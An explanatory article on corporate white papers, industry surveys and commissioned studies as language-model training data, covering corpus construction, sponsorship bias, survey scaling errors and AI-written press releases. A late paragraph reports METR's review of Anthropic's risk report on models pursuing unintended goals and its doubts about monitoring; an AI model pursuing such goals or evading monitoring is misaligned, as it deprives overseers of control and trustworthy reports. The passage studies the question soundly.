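# Corporate white papers, industry reports and marketing research as language model training data

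## What corporate grey literature is and how a training corpus is built

Large language models learn from a training corpus, which is text that their developers gather in bulk, most of it from the public web. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Companies write or commission some of this text, including white papers, industry surveys, press releases and studies by research firms. Few outsiders check these documents before publication, and many of them are meant to help sell something. How much weight they deserve in a corpus depends partly on the documents themselves and partly on how developers turn web pages into training data.

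### What counts as grey

Librarians call this kind of material grey literature. The standard definition comes from a 1997 conference in Luxembourg and covers whatever government, academics, business and industry produce, on paper or electronically, outside the control of commercial publishers. A 2004 conference in New York added that publishing must not be "the primary activity of the producing body". Market research firms don't clearly meet this condition, since selling reports is a good part of their business, but the studies they write for a client to give away fit it well enough.

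Schöpfel (2011), in *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature*, traced this history and proposed a narrower definition. The Prague definition covers only documents that are protected by intellectual property rights and are "of sufficient quality" for a library or an institutional repository to collect and keep. Librarians disagreed about the quality of grey literature. One paper that Schöpfel reviewed called it suspect even among researchers, while another held that the names of prestigious organisations guarantee it.

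The Luxembourg definition suits training data better, because web crawlers collect many files that no library would keep. Under this definition, "grey" describes how a document reaches readers, whatever its quality. Grey literature usually reaches them without independent peer review. Corporate grey literature is the part that companies issue or pay for. Promotional research is a narrower category, covering research that a company produces or commissions to help sell a product or service or to improve its own standing. An engineering report can be corporate grey literature without being promotional research, though the distinction is less clear when the report describes something the company sells.

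### The main kinds, and who checks them

A white paper explains a technical or business problem and usually recommends a solution. A typical example is Galmont Consulting's "Determining What to Automate" (2013), which is about choosing which software tests to automate. Garousi, Felderer and colleagues (2019), in *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research*, observe that software companies almost always have someone review a white paper or technical report before posting it. However, the reviewers are often colleagues the author knows. An academic journal has an independent editor and often uses anonymous referees, who have less reason to go easy on the author.

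Industry surveys look more like social science. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 nations for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) and weighted them by each nation's contribution to world GDP, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Eighty percent of respondents reported that AI had improved their productivity, but this was self-assessed. Weighting by GDP corrects for an uneven spread of countries, but not for the fact that people keen on AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. McKinsey does provide one useful check on its own numbers. In the previous year's survey, 32 percent expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce, about double the share now reporting that it had.

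In a commissioned study, the company being studied pays for the research. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Microsoft’s Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) is based on interviews with eight people at six organisations and a survey of 420 people with experience of the products. From these Forrester built a composite company with 10,000 employees and $2.5 billion in revenue, and estimated three-year benefits of $44.5 million against costs of $20.2 million, a return on investment of 120 percent. The client sees such a study before publication. In the disclosures to an earlier Microsoft study, Forrester (2025) stated that Microsoft had reviewed the work and given feedback, but that Forrester kept editorial control and accepts no changes that contradict its findings. It also warned that it makes no assumptions about the return other organisations would get. This policy is a real check on the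 client's influence, although the firm applying it is paid by the client.

A press release announces something in a form that journalists can copy. In June 2025, Gartner used one to predict that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Only the issuer's own managers, press officers and lawyers have to approve the text.

AI developers have their own forms of grey literature, the technical report and the system card. A system card describes a new model's capabilities, test results and risks. Technical reports vary a lot in quality. In its account of data processing, the *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an "industrial-grade" pipeline and a "rigorously optimized" mixing strategy but gives no document counts or weights. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gives a count for nearly every step.

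### The tier of "high credibility"

Researchers reviewing evidence in software engineering have had to decide how much to trust corporate grey literature, because much of their field's practical knowledge appears nowhere else. Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, examined 446 literature reviews and found 126 that used or searched for grey literature. Consultants and companies had produced more of it than anyone else. Only 7 of the 126 reviews applied additional criteria to judge its quality.

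Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017), in *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, offer guidance on judging grey literature by sorting it into three tiers. The top tier, labelled "high credibility", includes white papers, books, magazines and government reports. The middle tier includes annual reports, news articles, videos and question-and-answer sites, and the bottom tier includes blogs, emails and tweets.

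The reasoning depends on two properties, outlet control and expertise. Outlet control is the extent to which content is produced, moderated or edited by explicit and transparent criteria. Expertise is how far a reader can establish the producer's authority and knowledge. A white paper plausibly does well on both because an identifiable firm publishes it and colleagues have usually reviewed the draft. In their later chapter, Garousi and colleagues suggest that such papers could even count as peer-reviewed, but concede that the reviewers lack the independence of academic referees.

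Neither property reflects whether the producer profits when readers believe the document. The resulting order oddly ranks a listed company's annual report, whose accounts an outside auditor has examined, below a white paper that no outsider needs to have seen. Both properties come from *Shades of Grey* (Adams, Smart and Huff, 2017), which is more cautious. Its discussion puts "company publications" in a middle ground where a reader cannot fully determine either property, and it describes the boundaries between tiers as fuzzy and the examples as only illustrative.

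The tier accounts for only one of the twenty points in the guidelines' checklist, and another covers vested interest. Garousi and colleagues tried the checklist on five documents, including the Galmont white paper, which came from a firm that sells advice. The white paper scored 16, against a suggested pass mark of 10. It received full marks for its outlet, its freedom from vested interest and its publisher's reputation. It lost points for having no individual author, no authoritative references, no links to related work and no measurable impact. Whether white papers in general belong in the top tier depends on how accurate company-funded research is.

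### From crawl to corpus

Corpus builders have too many documents to use any such checklist. They need rules that a computer can apply to billions of documents, and *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes how they usually start with crude rules that need little compute. The textbook order is crawling, text extraction, deduplication, quality filtering, mixing and training. *Olmo 3* shows what happens at each stage.

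The Olmo team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which together held 252.6 billion documents. The team collected PDFs, the format companies use for most white papers, in a separate crawl that started from academic sites and gathered 238 million files.

**Text extraction.** Software extracts the plain text from each web page, and a text-recognition model does the same for PDFs. This step tends to lose anything that exists only as an image or in the layout, such as a sponsor's logo on a web page. The Olmo team also removed URL references from the PDFs. The team then used simple rules to remove web pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, full of spam phrases or not in English. This left 38.8 billion web documents before deduplication.

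**Deduplication.** Removing exact copies cut the web pool to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. A further pass deleted long passages that recurred across pages, which made up about 14 percent of the remaining text. This stage matters more than any other for a press release that hundreds of sites reprint. The Olmo team kept only the most recent version from each cluster of near-identical pages. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, takes close to the opposite approach. It treats the number of copies as an indirect sign of quality and repeats web documents three times if they have 2 to 5 duplicates, eight times if they have 101 to 1,000, and ten times if they have more. A release with 500 copies would enter the Olmo corpus once, before any later weighting, and the K2-V2 corpus eight times.

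Quality filtering uses a small model, the quality classifier, to score every document by how closely it resembles chosen examples of good text. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), who documented an earlier corpus from the same institute in *Dolma*, call the term "quality filter" inappropriate because the selection criteria are "inherently ideological". Albalak and colleagues define "high-quality" text as text that humans wrote and that has probably been edited. A white paper can meet that standard even if its claims are false. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands, which gave 480 bins.

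**Mixing.** The builder now decides how often the model will see each class of text. If class *i* has *n* tokens available and a sampling weight *w*, its share of the training mix is

$$s_i = \frac{w_i\,n_i}{\sum_j w_j\,n_j}$$

A weight of 0 drops the class, a weight of 1 uses each of its tokens once on average, and a weight of 4 uses each token four times on average. Dividing the number of tokens each class has in Olmo 3's final mix by the number it has in the pool gives the weights the developers used.

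| Source in Olmo 3 | Pool (billion tokens) | Mix (billion tokens) | Weight | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 | 2.6% |
| Papers with LaTeX | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 | 0.04% |

The team chose the weights to improve performance on a set of test tasks, not to rate the sources' reliability. It trained many very small models on different mixtures, measured how well each predicted the correct answers to the tasks, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average, subject to a cap on repetition. A source therefore gains weight if it helps with the tests, which lean towards science, mathematics and code. Wikipedia has a lower weight than the PDFs, and mathematical web pages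 have more than six times Wikipedia's weight.

The formula also shows that changing a class's weight has a larger proportional effect on its share of the mix when the class is small. If corporate documents made up 2 percent of a pool in which every class had a weight of 1, halving their weight would reduce them to about 1 percent of the mix, and doubling it would raise them to about 3.9 percent. Halving the weight of a class that made up 80 percent of the pool would reduce it only to about 67 percent.

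But a builder can give corporate documents a special weight only if it knows which documents are corporate. The Olmo team sorted its web pages by topic and quality score, and deliberately did not sort them by format. A vendor's white paper on databases therefore goes in the same bin as a university's tutorial on databases if the two score alike. Within each topic, the team then repeated higher-scoring pages more often. In one example curve, the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times.

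**Training.** The model processes the finished mix in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Each repetition of a document reinforces the adjustment, but the returns diminish rapidly after the first few. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, 22 percent of them from high-scoring web pages, so a document that the classifier scored highly could appear again near the end of training.

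### Three meanings of trust

Developers deciding whether to trust a white paper as training data face three separate questions: whether to include it, whether to repeat it, and whether the model should take its claims as true.

Text is included in a training corpus if its weight is above zero. A builder can have good reasons to include unreliable text. A model trained without advertisements will be poor at recognising them, and a user may well want help reading a vendor's report.

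Repetition determines how much weight a document gets once it is in the corpus. Albalak and colleagues make the same distinction in technical terms, with filtering assigning each document a zero or a one, while mixing can assign any whole number. Developers repeat a class of documents because they judge that the model should learn more from it, and they may want the model to learn vocabulary, style or problem-solving as much as facts.

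The formula has no term for whether a model believes a claim, which here means stating it as fact in answer to a plain question. Builders don't set this directly. It depends on the rest of the corpus, on whether the text makes clear who is speaking, and on the later training that turns the model into an assistant. Two models could train on the same Forrester study the same number of times and learn different things from its 120 percent figure. One might learn that a research firm, in a study Microsoft paid for, calculated this return for a composite company, while the other might learn that AI agents return 120 percent.

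## How accurate company-funded and promotional research is

The best measurements of the accuracy of company-funded research come from medicine. Clinical trial reports usually name the funder, and many trials test the same kind of product, so researchers can compare company-funded studies with the rest. They call the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them sponsorship bias.

### What medicine has measured

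Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, pooled these comparisons in 2012 and again in 2017. The 2012 review combined 48 papers. It found that company-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2014). The 2017 update, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covered 75 papers, which compared more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the update, company-funded studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would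 mean that about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies did.

Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Still, the reviewers found that results and conclusions agreed less often in company-funded studies (a ratio of 0.83), so some of the bias is in how authors describe their numbers. A reader who sees only the abstract, or a model trained mostly on summaries and news stories, gets the more biased part of the research.

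The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Company-funded trials did about as well as others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a small comparison of literature reviews on artificially sweetened drinks, had a similar result. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies had favourable results, against one of the 23 without industry sponsors, though four sponsored reviews are too few to estimate the size of the gap reliably. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias on the standard checklist, so readers could not have used it to decide which ones to discount.

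*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 highly cited trials. Companies alone funded 303 of them, and 279 of those (92.1 percent) had conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. Another 106 trials had both company and other funders, and 85 of those (80.2 percent) had conclusions that favoured the sponsor.

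These percentages don't measure how much of the success is due to bias. A company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail, and trials of drugs that work probably get more citations. The study also has no independent group for comparison, because a trial with no sponsor can't have a result that favours its sponsor.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials in which different funders tested the same two psychiatric drugs against each other. This avoids the problem that companies choose promising drugs. For example, Wyeth paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a competitor's drug, Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials in the data, a drug looked 49 percent more effective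 when its maker sponsored the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without that sponsorship.

Most of this gap arose because trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors had chosen patients or doses to suit their drugs, though unrecorded features of the trials could have contributed.

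Many of the published trials may have been reported accurately, with the bias coming from trials that were never published. Filtering training data by checking documents one at a time can't correct for that.

### Cases without the expected pattern

Industry-funded studies sometimes report smaller effects than other studies. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, collected 63 animal studies of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, as a treatment for clogged arteries. The average benefit was about 2.0 standard deviations in studies without industry money and about 0.7 in studies with it. As one explanation, the researchers suggest that companies gain from caution at this stage because an overly hopeful animal study can lead them into an expensive human trial that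 fails. If so, the bias follows the sponsor's interest, which isn't always in a large effect. Still, 18 of the 19 studies with industry money had conclusions that favoured the statin, against 21 of 28 without it. Only three of the 63 studies were funded by industry alone, which limits what anyone can conclude.

In nutrition, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* (Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 67 trials of probiotics and similar additives in infant formula. It found no significant link between funding and most clinical outcomes, except for antibiotic use and the trial authors' conclusions about weight gain. But food companies funded 40 of the trials and only 11 had a declared funder outside industry, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Cochrane found.

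Industry-funded work had a higher share of positive outcomes in ten of the eleven studies that Probst and colleagues found on sponsorship in surgical research. Only five of the eleven reported a significant association, but several of the other six may have been too small to detect a modest difference. The one clear exception was in head and neck surgery, where 35 percent of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, against 51 percent of the others.

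### The step to white papers

Almost all of this evidence is about papers in scientific journals, and many of the trials also had to satisfy a regulator. Nobody seems to have done a similar count for white papers, so applying the medical figures to them is an inference.

Corporate white papers and marketing research are probably more biased than drug trials. A company can commission five customer studies and publish only the best one, which is the kind of selective publication Oostrom found in drug trials, but there is no registry where outsiders could look for the other four. White papers also aren't peer reviewed, and those that companies draft with AI sometimes cite works that don't exist.

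The closest medical equivalent is probably the conference poster. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) describes how drug companies use posters and short abstracts to spread marketing messages, because these usually get no peer review and authors can change them until the last minute. In one review of 29,729 conference abstracts, only 44 percent later became full papers, and those with positive results were more likely to. Doctors may therefore remember a promising poster and never hear that the final study failed.

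Fugh-Berman also describes laboratory research on whether drugs for anaemia in cancer patients could encourage tumours to grow. Of 34 studies by researchers without industry funding, 32 found that the drugs set off cell signals that might do so. None of the ten groups that the manufacturers funded or employed reported such signals.

The comparison with medicine could overstate the problem for some white papers. An engineer who follows a vendor's installation guide quickly finds out whether it works, but patients can't tell whether a drug trial was right by taking the drug. Many white papers are also mostly explanation, with a sales pitch on the last page.

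Unreviewed work can also go wrong without a commercial sponsor. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* concerns an economics doctoral student's preprint about AI's effects on scientific discovery. The preprint had become prominent before any journal had reviewed it, and MIT sought its withdrawal to limit the effects of misconduct. Lack of review and commercial sponsorship are separate problems, and promotional research often has both.

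### How one answer becomes ten billion dollars

Vendor surveys have a further problem that doesn't require any bias on the vendor's part. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, showed how a single respondent can determine a national estimate. Suppose a survey asks *n* people how much they lost to cybercrime, and respondent *i* reports a loss of *r*. To estimate losses for a population of *N*, the surveyor scales up the total:

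$$\text{estimated loss} = \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

When a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate losses across a population of 200 million, each dollar a respondent reports adds $200,000 to the estimate. If one person claims to have lost $50,000 and the other 999 report nothing, the estimated national loss is $10 billion.

Overstated and understated losses in a survey don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who forgets a $500 loss lowers the total by $500, while someone who exaggerates or misplaces a decimal point can raise it by any amount. In a 2006 identity theft survey by the US Federal Trade Commission, analysts discarded two of about 5,000 answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it did not match the record. Including them would have raised the estimate from $15.6 billion to about $52 billion.

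In slides with the same title, Florêncio and Herley (2016) combined different kinds of error in an invented survey about gambling. In a population of 230 million, one person in a thousand won an average of $100 last week, so the true total is $23 million. The surveyor contacts 50,000 people, who happen to include 100 gamblers, twice the expected number. Only a tenth reply, but gamblers are ten times as likely to reply as others, so the 5,000 or so respondents include all 100 gamblers. Ninety-nine of them exaggerate fivefold and claim $500 each, and the other claims $1 million.

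The claims add up to $1,049,500. Multiplying that by 46,000 gives an estimate of about $48 billion, more than 2,000 times the true figure. The one large claim accounts for about 95 percent of the estimate. The surveyor could still report a margin of error of a fraction of a percent, because that margin covers only the role of chance in choosing whom to contact.

A mean far above the median is a warning sign. When Gartner surveyed phishing victims in 2007, the median loss was $200 and the mean was $857. If losses were distributed the way economists model wealth, the top 1 percent of victims would account for 59 percent of the total. Florêncio and Herley advise ignoring surveys that don't give the median, and most of the cybercrime surveys they examined left it out. Estimates are even less reliable when few respondents are victims. A 2003 survey by the research firm Javelin had three victims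 among 4,000 people and produced an estimate of $367 million.

Percentages are much less sensitive to individual answers. When 80 percent of McKinsey's respondents say that AI has made them more productive, each answer counts only as a yes or a no, so no single answer can change the figure much, though a skewed sample still can.

Florêncio and Herley both worked for Microsoft, so their criticism is itself corporate research. It is also some of the most useful writing on the subject, which is a reason not to treat all company publications alike.

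### The ransomware paper

Even a paper with a university's name on it can get a count badly wrong. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), wrongly stated that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the four authors were from the MIT Sloan School of Management and two were from Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk software.

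The exact figure was 80.83 percent, or 2,272 of 2,811 attacks. Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by eight criminal groups they labelled "AI-enabled", without establishing that AI played a part in each one. If a group had ever used a chatbot to write an email, this method would count every attack it carried out that year.

The total of 2,811 matches the combined 2024 attacks of the ten leading "AI-associated" groups listed in a later table in the paper. The 80.83 percent therefore appears to be eight groups' share of the attacks by those ten, leaving out all other ransomware groups. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

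Trade journalists repeated the statistic before anyone had checked it. Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025) that it came from "comprehensive, real-world data". Security researchers then read the method, and Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of the ransomware groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He also pointed out that the firms that investigate break-ins still mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched devices, according to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*.

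MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was updating it. Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it. That is reasonable, but hard to reconcile with reporting a figure to two decimal places. The paper would have scored well for its publisher's reputation and its named, expert authors on the checklist that Garousi and colleagues proposed for grey literature.

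### Vendor and independent results on AI

Companies that sell AI also publish tests of how well it works, and outsiders have tested the same claims for a few products. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The researchers asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and the group with Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster.

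METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got a very different answer two years later. Its study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Beforehand they expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

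These trials are compatible, because a small program written from scratch is close to the best case for a coding assistant and a large project that the developer already knows is close to the worst. The Copilot figure is probably correct for the task tested, but it is wrong when presented in a brochure as a general claim about programmers. The mistaken beliefs of the developers in METR's trial cast more doubt on vendor research as a whole, because many vendor surveys ask people to estimate how much time a product has saved them.

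METR's result was also soon outdated, although the study was careful and independent. In a February 2026 follow-up, METR estimated that developers from the original trial now finished about 18 percent faster with AI, though the uncertainty range included a small slowdown. METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. That probably made the benefit look smaller than it was. A model that learned in 2025 that AI slows programmers down would soon have been out of date.

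Epic's sepsis model performed worse in an outside test than in the company's own documents. Epic sells patient-record software to hospitals, and the model warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The usual measure of such a model is the chance that it scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic's documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and got 0.63. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. Hundreds of hospitals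 had installed the model before this test was published.

Unreviewed reports can also be too pessimistic. In July 2025 MIT NANDA, a project on networks of AI agents, published *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues. The report is best known for claiming that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which journalists often shortened to "95 percent of AI pilots fail". The evidence came from interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public AI projects.

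The report's own figures for custom-built tools don't support the shortened version. About 60 percent of organisations had looked into such tools, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into use, which is a success rate of 25 percent for pilots. Projects also counted as successes only if they had a measurable effect within a short time. The report recommends the kind of connected, learning agents that NANDA works on, and pessimism about existing products can help promote them.

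### When the companies were right

The evidence so far favours the outsiders, but the companies have done better at forecasting. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead arrived in six to 18 months.

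The superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was also too cautious. He predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and the best models scored 94 percent in September.

Company leaders do worse on other scorecards. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Three of the four came from company leaders, including the prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. But this small tracker picks the most publicized predictions and grades each against its deadline, so a forecast that comes true six months late counts as a miss, just like one that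 never comes true. Todd's method, which gives credit for being nearly right, is fairer if a reader needs to know the direction of change rather than the date.

Outsiders' forecasts were sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

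The good forecasting record of company leaders has two plausible explanations. They may have learned from seeing unreleased models months before anyone else. Or they may have been optimistic because they always have a reason to be, and optimistic forecasts happened to be right in a period of very fast progress. Eighteen months is too short a record to distinguish between these explanations. In either case, skill at forecasting the whole field is little evidence that a company's claims about its own product are accurate.

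Companies also publish findings that seem to work against their interests. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt (2026) in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This seems like a modest admission from a company that sells coding tools, but it also reassures regulators, who worry about AI systems that improve themselves, so it is unclear whether the finding served the company's interests. In an interview that The News International published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may refer to different periods or measures, but someone who read only one would get the wrong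 impression of what the company believes.

In its risk report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from its models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. METR (2026), in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But it judged the report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report's conclusion may therefore be right even though the support for it is weaker than it looks, and a training corpus would contain only the public version.

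### Which kinds of claim hold up

Specifications are probably the most reliable claims in corporate documents. If a company misstates a product's price, file formats or memory limits, its customers find out quickly and may have a contract they can cite. This is an inference from companies' incentives, since nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of specifications the way Cochrane measured trials.

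Siena and colleagues found that, among the most-cited trials, 91.8 percent of those with only industry funding had a full protocol available, compared with 72.1 percent of the others. The industry-only trials were also more likely to publish their analysis plans. But only one of these 303 trials had made available the data outsiders would need to recheck its results, compared with 15 of the other 297.

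Statements that go against a company's own interest also deserve more trust than the rest of a document, because the company lacks the usual motive to exaggerate them. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, publicly grades its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69. Self-grading creates an incentive to be generous, so the true record is unlikely to be much better. The DeepMind case shows, though, that a reader has to work out what the company's interest is before deciding that a statement goes against it.

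Comparisons with competitors are much weaker evidence. Oostrom found that drug companies tended to compare their drugs with weaker ones, and that bias remained even when the competing drug was the same. A software vendor has even more freedom because it can choose the competitor, version, settings and task, so its comparison can mislead even if every detail is accurate.

Estimates of market sizes and total losses depend on scaling up a few survey answers, and they vary widely. Florêncio and Herley collected estimates of cybercrime losses ranging from $560 million, given by a Cisco engineer, to about $1 trillion, given by AT&T's head of security, which is nearly 1,800 times as much. At least one of these figures must be wrong by a factor of 40 or more, unless the two speakers meant entirely different things by cybercrime.

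Claims about financial returns may be the least reliable, because they combine a favourable comparison with a chain of assumptions about costs and benefits. Medicine again has the best data. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed economic studies of statins and found that every study sponsored by a drug company judged that company's statin to be good value, whether compared with a placebo or a competing statin, even though competing statins can't all be better value than each other. Forrester's claim of a 120 percent return from Microsoft's AI agents is similar, and it describes a composite company, so nobody can check after three years whether the company earned that return.

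## How much corporate writing is now produced with AI

Most research on the accuracy of company documents covers text that people wrote. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have also been writing with AI, which can invent facts and sources in fluent prose. Researchers have measured how much press release text comes from AI, but nobody seems to have done the same for white papers.

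### Estimating a share without judging any document

Detectors often misjudge whether AI wrote a particular press release. Estimating the AI share of thousands of press releases is easier, because it only requires counting words. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* to measure ChatGPT use in peer reviews for AI conferences.

The method works because AI models overuse certain words. In one conference's 2024 reviews, the chance of finding "meticulous" in a sentence was about 35 times what it had been, and the chance of finding "intricate" was 11 times as high, according to Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. Suppose a word appears in 2 percent of human texts and 10 percent of AI texts. If it appears in 4 percent of a new sample, and a fraction *a* of that sample is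 AI text, then

$$0.04 = (1-a)\times 0.02 + a\times 0.10$$

which gives *a* = 0.02/0.08, or 25 percent. Nobody has to decide which texts make up that quarter.

One word is weak evidence, because a change of topic could also double its frequency. The researchers therefore use a long list of words, each of which may imply a slightly different share, and choose the value of *a* that makes the whole sample most probable. This is called maximum likelihood. For sentences *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, they maximise

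$$\mathcal{L}(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big[(1-a)\,P(x_i)+a\,Q(x_i)\big]$$

where *P* is the probability of a sentence if a person wrote it and *Q* is its probability if AI did. To calculate *P*, they go through the list and multiply together the human frequency of each word that is in the sentence and one minus the human frequency of each word that isn't. They calculate *Q* in the same way from AI frequencies. With a single word on the list, the answer is again 25 percent.

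The human word frequencies come from texts older than ChatGPT, and the AI frequencies come from texts that the researchers have a model write for the same purpose. Multiplying the frequencies treats words as independent, which they aren't, so the researchers tested the method on mixtures with a known AI share. For conference reviews, its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. The best method that classified texts individually had errors as large as 11.2 points.

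### Press releases

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, applied this method to as many as 537,413 English-language press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. The releases came from three distribution services: PRNewswire, which mostly serves larger companies; PRWeb, which is cheaper and attracts smaller ones; and Newswire, which reaches both traditional and online media.

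Before ChatGPT's release, the method attributed 2 to 3 percent of the text to AI, and these were false positives. The estimates began to rise in early 2023. On Newswire, the estimated AI share was 24.3 percent in December 2023 and 23.8 percent in September 2024. On PRNewswire, it was 16.4 percent and 16.5 percent in the same months. On PRWeb, it levelled off at around 15 percent, although the data end in January 2024.

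The share of text produced with AI varied less by topic than by press release service. In the last quarter of 2023, it was highest for science and technology releases, at 16.8 percent on both PRNewswire and PRWeb. Business releases were at 14.0 percent on PRNewswire and 15.6 percent on PRWeb, and releases on people and culture were at about 14 percent on both. The remaining topics were between 11 and 12 percent.

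These percentages are shares of sentences, so 24 percent could mean that AI wrote about a quarter of the releases in full, or about a quarter of the sentences in every release.

The method somewhat overestimates the share of AI-written text in press releases. The team tested it on mixtures of older and AI-written releases in known proportions and published the results in a 2025 preprint of the study. When the true share in the PRNewswire mixture was 15 percent, the estimate was 18 percent. Correcting the September 2024 figures for this error gives about 13 percent for PRNewswire and 21 percent for Newswire.

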